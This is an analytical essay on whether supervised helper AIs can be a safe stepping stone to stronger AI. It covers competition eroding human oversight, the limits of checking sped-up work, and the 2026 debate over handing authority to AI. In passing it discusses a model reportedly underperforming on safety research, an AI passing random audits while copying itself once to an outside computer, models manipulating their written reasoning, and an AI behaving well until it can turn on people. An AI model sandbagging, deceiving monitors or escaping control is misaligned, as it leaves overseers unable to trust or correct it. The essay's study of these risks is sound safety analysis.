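In the stepping-stone story, helpers only have to hold off ruthless AGI until people have used them to find something better. Byrnes objected that these people might be hardly more competent than people today, short of time, or too late to help at all.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks that people can use AIs of intermediate ability to work on making the next generation safe, if they can control those AIs' motives and limit what they can do. People then don't need to become much more competent themselves, as long as the AIs can do most of the research.

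In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes thought LLMs weren't competent enough to make a huge difference to the safety of stronger AIs. The Navier–Stokes proof is a reason to expect more of them, at least where the question is precise and a computer can check the answer.

Byrnes is trying to work out what to write in the reward function of a brain-like AGI so that it won't try to kill everyone. Nobody has stated this problem as precisely as mathematicians stated the Navier–Stokes problem, and a computer can't check an answer. Methods that make LLMs safer may not help if the AGI learns differently from LLMs.

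People also have to know that their helpers are really trying. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

A model could do safety research badly for many reasons, so poor performance alone doesn't show that it has the goal of making the research fail. But if helper AIs are meant to be a stepping stone to something better, a helper that quietly does poor safety research is worse than one that refuses, because its supervisors may wrongly believe they have made progress.

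A common answer is to have trusted AIs check the work of stronger ones. Byrnes doubts that this will carry over to brain-like AGI. If an AGI has spent six months building a company, a weaker AI can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what the AGI learned. That could take almost as much work as repeating the project, and the new ideas might also change the weaker AI's motives.

It is harder to estimate how much time people with helpers would have. In *AI #195*, also from November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down. Companies can use the same helpers to make their models more capable. Unless they direct enough of that help to safety, or agree to slow down, better helpers will also shorten the time people have to use them.

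## Would people stay in charge of their helpers?

Byrnes thought people could lose control of their helper AIs even if nobody ever built a ruthless AGI and every helper sincerely tried to do what its supervisor wanted. This could happen if people understood less and less of what their helpers did.

An AI can move along Byrnes's continuum from helper towards autonomous AI without any change in its motives, because a supervisor who understands less of what the AI does is less clearly in control of it. A café owner who reads every supplier contract before the helper signs it controls what the café buys. A year later, the helper may be making forty small deals a day, using patterns in weather, prices and customers' habits that the owner has never tried to follow. The owner can still veto any deal but doesn't know which ones to veto. Byrnes asked how far supervisors really understand what their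 AIs are doing and how.

### How competition could wear supervision down

Byrnes expected competition to push people along this continuum even if they would rather stay where they are. Some people will let their AIs make fast decisions for complicated reasons that nobody checks. They will get things done sooner than people who insist on checking, so they will control more resources. The typical AI will then work for somebody who checks very little, and Byrnes thought human supervision might drop to zero very quickly.

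Most business could end up running without supervision even if no cautious firm relaxes its rules. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One supervises its AIs and grows by 20% a year, while the other has stopped checking its AIs and grows by 25%. After twenty years the second firm is more than twice as big as the first, so most of their combined business runs without supervision. In practice, the cautious firm's managers would probably have relaxed several rules by then as well.

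Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described similar pressure on whole societies. They argued that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AIs do the work better, institutions lose that reason to serve people. A government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. This could happen even if no AI sought power and every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

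The commenter who objected to Byrnes's description of Christiano said the effect of competition is a complicated empirical question. The answer depends largely on how much checking slows an AI down.

### What a thirtyfold speed-up leaves for people to do

Byrnes warned that people can fool themselves about this. Someone may wonder whether helper AIs will be safe, and answer that humans will supervise them extremely closely. An hour later, the same person may wonder whether helpers can compete, and answer that they will have all the usual advantages of AI, such as very fast thinking and enormous experience. Each answer is plausible, but they may not both be true of the same AI.

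The commenter's arithmetic about a thirtyfold speed-up shows the conflict. Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, and AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it instantly. People still need 100 × (1 − *p*) days, so the project can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), a limit known as Amdahl's law. For a thirtyfold speed-up, 1 − *p* can be no more than 1/30, so all the remaining human work, including checking, has to fit into about 3% of the original time.

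| Speed-up | Least share of the work AI must do | Human time left for each eight-hour day's worth of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 4 hours |
| 10 times | 90% | 48 minutes |
| 30 times | 97% | 16 minutes |
| 100 times | 99% | 5 minutes |

In sixteen minutes, a supervisor could read a summary of a day's research but could not check much of it. A company could hire more supervisors, since thirty people can read the results of thirty experiments at once. But extra staff won't help much with a decision that depends on all thirty results and must be made before the next step can begin.

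The commenter didn't think this had to mean losing control. The developer would have an off switch, and other AIs would very likely monitor the work, even if humans looked at only about 1% of it. Checking 1% of requests properly would be enough to rule out some specific dangers.

A random 1% check is much more likely to catch repeated misbehaviour than a single act. If an AI quietly puts flaws into 500 pieces of work, the chance that the check misses all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it needs to misbehave only once, for example by copying itself to an outside computer, the chance of missing it is 99%, and the off switch may be useless afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the person checking can recognise a flaw. The commenter acknowledged that recognising flaws could be much harder if AIs can compete only by doing things people can't follow, and that an AI might behave well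 until it had a good opportunity to turn on people.

Another commenter suggested involving people only at the key points of big plans. For example, someone could ask the AI for a plan to cure cancer, read it, and tell the AI to carry it out if it seems safe. The commenter argued that a fully autonomous AI would then have no real competitive advantage.

That is partly right. Suppose an AI does 400 hours of human work in four hours. One hour spent on approval reduces the speed-up from a hundredfold to eightyfold, which a cautious company could probably accept. Ten approvals of four hours each would reduce it to about ninefold. So people can approve work occasionally, but not often, without losing most of the speed-up, and somebody who approves ten weeks' worth of work after an hour's reading is taking nearly all of it on trust. Even one approval may be too slow when decisions must be made in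 seconds, as when one AI defends a computer network against another.

### How much supervision was left in 2026

The companies that build AI are a good place to look for this erosion, because they use the most capable models and compete fiercely. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report Google published in October, states that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. People were still this involved even though AI was already writing most of Google's production code.

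The 88% can't be used directly in the formula, because it counts a change that needs one sentence of guidance the same as one that needs a week of work. It also doesn't measure how well people understood the changes they steered. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with a human steering most of the changes.

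Anthropic had apparently gone further. It said Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If writing code were the whole job, that would allow a speed-up of up to tenfold. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. By the formula, AI would have to do at least half of the work to double its speed. The comparison is rough, since models can improve faster for other reasons, but it suggests that much of what limits research is not writing code.

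Competition had also begun to limit what outsiders could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but the public couldn't check them properly.

By September, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, or about 76% of the total if taken at face value, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that one of the company's main methods of supervision, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, was becoming less reliable as models got better at manipulating that reasoning. This is a problem for the commenter's reply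 to Byrnes, because people can monitor everything that goes in and out of an AI and still be misled.

AIs could also work for longer without help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so by late 2027 an AI might do nearly seven weeks' worth of work between instructions.

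If a model succeeds only half the time, somebody has to check its work to find the failures. Suppose a person needs an hour to check each attempt at a 27-hour task. With two attempts for each success, on average, checking alone limits the speed-up to about thirteenfold. A computer can check the answers to METR's long tasks, which largely spares people this work, but many real decisions don't have answers that a computer can check. In a survey of over 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI in Science*, scientists already describe a lot of demand for checking what AI produces and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

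AIs were still much worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. People were better at choosing the direction of research, so they had a practical reason to keep doing it. Byrnes's mechanism begins only when people lose that advantage, so their involvement in 2026 is weak evidence against him.

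### Loyal helpers for bad people

Even if people do stay in charge, some of them will be terrible. Byrnes gave the example of Vladimir Putin with a super-smart, loyal helper. His optimistic answer was that Putin's opponents would have such helpers too, so perhaps it would be fine.

Attackers and defenders were already using AI against each other in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) noted that a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. In the same month, AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and defenders were hurrying to repair them. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expected other AI abilities to bring similar races to put them to good use before malicious people can misuse them.

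The optimistic answer works best between countries of similar strength. It works less well for a ruler's opponents at home, who might have no helpers, or only ones the government can switch off. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but a ruler with enough loyal AIs would need far fewer of them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions applies especially strongly here, because a dictator who no longer needs people's work has even less reason to care what they want.

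Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which may stop a thief with a subscription. But a model that refuses its user is obeying its developer instead, so this training wouldn't stop whoever controls the developer, such as a government with its own AI company.

### Would it be wrong to keep AI servants?

Byrnes also worried that a world of helper AIs might amount to an "AI slave society". He thought this might be bad, and the concern is more plausible if powerful AIs will be conscious, as he strongly expects. One could reply that a helper that sincerely enjoys helping is not much like a slave, since nobody is forcing it to do anything it dislikes. This reply is weaker because the helper's owners chose what it would enjoy, and because nobody knows how to confirm that it enjoys anything.

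Byrnes also pointed out that the arrangement could fail even if it were morally acceptable. Some people would believe it was wrong and try to free the AIs, through advocacy and regulation or by acting on their own. If they succeeded, they would have created autonomous AIs, perhaps without having worked out how to give them good values.

By 2026, some people thought this danger was close. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much wellbeing as possible, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Hendrycks is a critic describing other people's motives, but his warning points to a weakness in the camp's picture of a few large developers. Having few developers to supervise makes regulation easier, but it also means that a few employees with the right access could free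 the most powerful AIs in the world.

Several US states have moved to ban legal status for AIs and to reject the possibility that they are conscious, according to Heather Alexander's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Such laws might block efforts to free AIs through regulation, but they would do little to stop somebody acting alone. If the AIs were conscious, the laws would also make any wrong done to them harder to put right.

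### Getting what people want

A helper gives people what they want, including things they might reject on reflection. People can replace a frank helper with a more flattering one, so companies competing for customers have a reason to make their helpers flattering.

Byrnes considered the reply that societies have always contained many people who are wrong about important things and don't want to find out, and have muddled through anyway. He tentatively thought that muddling through would not work against ruthless AGI, because one group's mistake could be enough to kill everyone. The only option might then be to shift power, perhaps aggressively, towards a group with more accurate beliefs, whether humans or autonomous AIs.

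This conclusion is alarming because almost every political faction thinks its own beliefs are the accurate ones, and a helper would assist any of them in taking power. Handing the decision to autonomous AIs would give up people's say in their own future, which is the main thing helpers were supposed to preserve.

One commenter hoped that methods for combining many people's wishes might gradually develop into methods for working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Byrnes said the idea sounded lovely if true, but was far more ambitious than what people working on such methods usually have in mind.

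### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show AI does something more safely than people, it makes little sense for people to keep doing it.

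Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that people will really want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that AIs might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. This fits Byrnes's competitive mechanism, since a country could dislike such weapons and still feel forced to build them. But Amodei also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

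Rival executives objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that the reporting had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

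Amodei's distinction is useful and resembles Byrnes's own. The passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, so the car is a helper. But a large enough task can amount to governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested a possible future economy in which AIs distribute resources to people according to what the AIs think is worth rewarding, perhaps on the basis of human values. People could also reach much the same result by handing over many smaller tasks, without ever voting on it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quoted, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

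Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry already expects something like this. He calls it a "silent consensus", and told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. If he is right, erosion is more likely, because a company that expects to lose control anyway has little reason to accept a disadvantage now to keep it.

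Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. But he and OpenAI agreed on some limits. He wants meaningful human supervision wherever AI helps to build the next generation of AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Limits like these could stop the process Byrnes described if every serious competitor had to obey them, because nobody would then gain by supervising less. A company that adopted them alone would risk falling behind the others.
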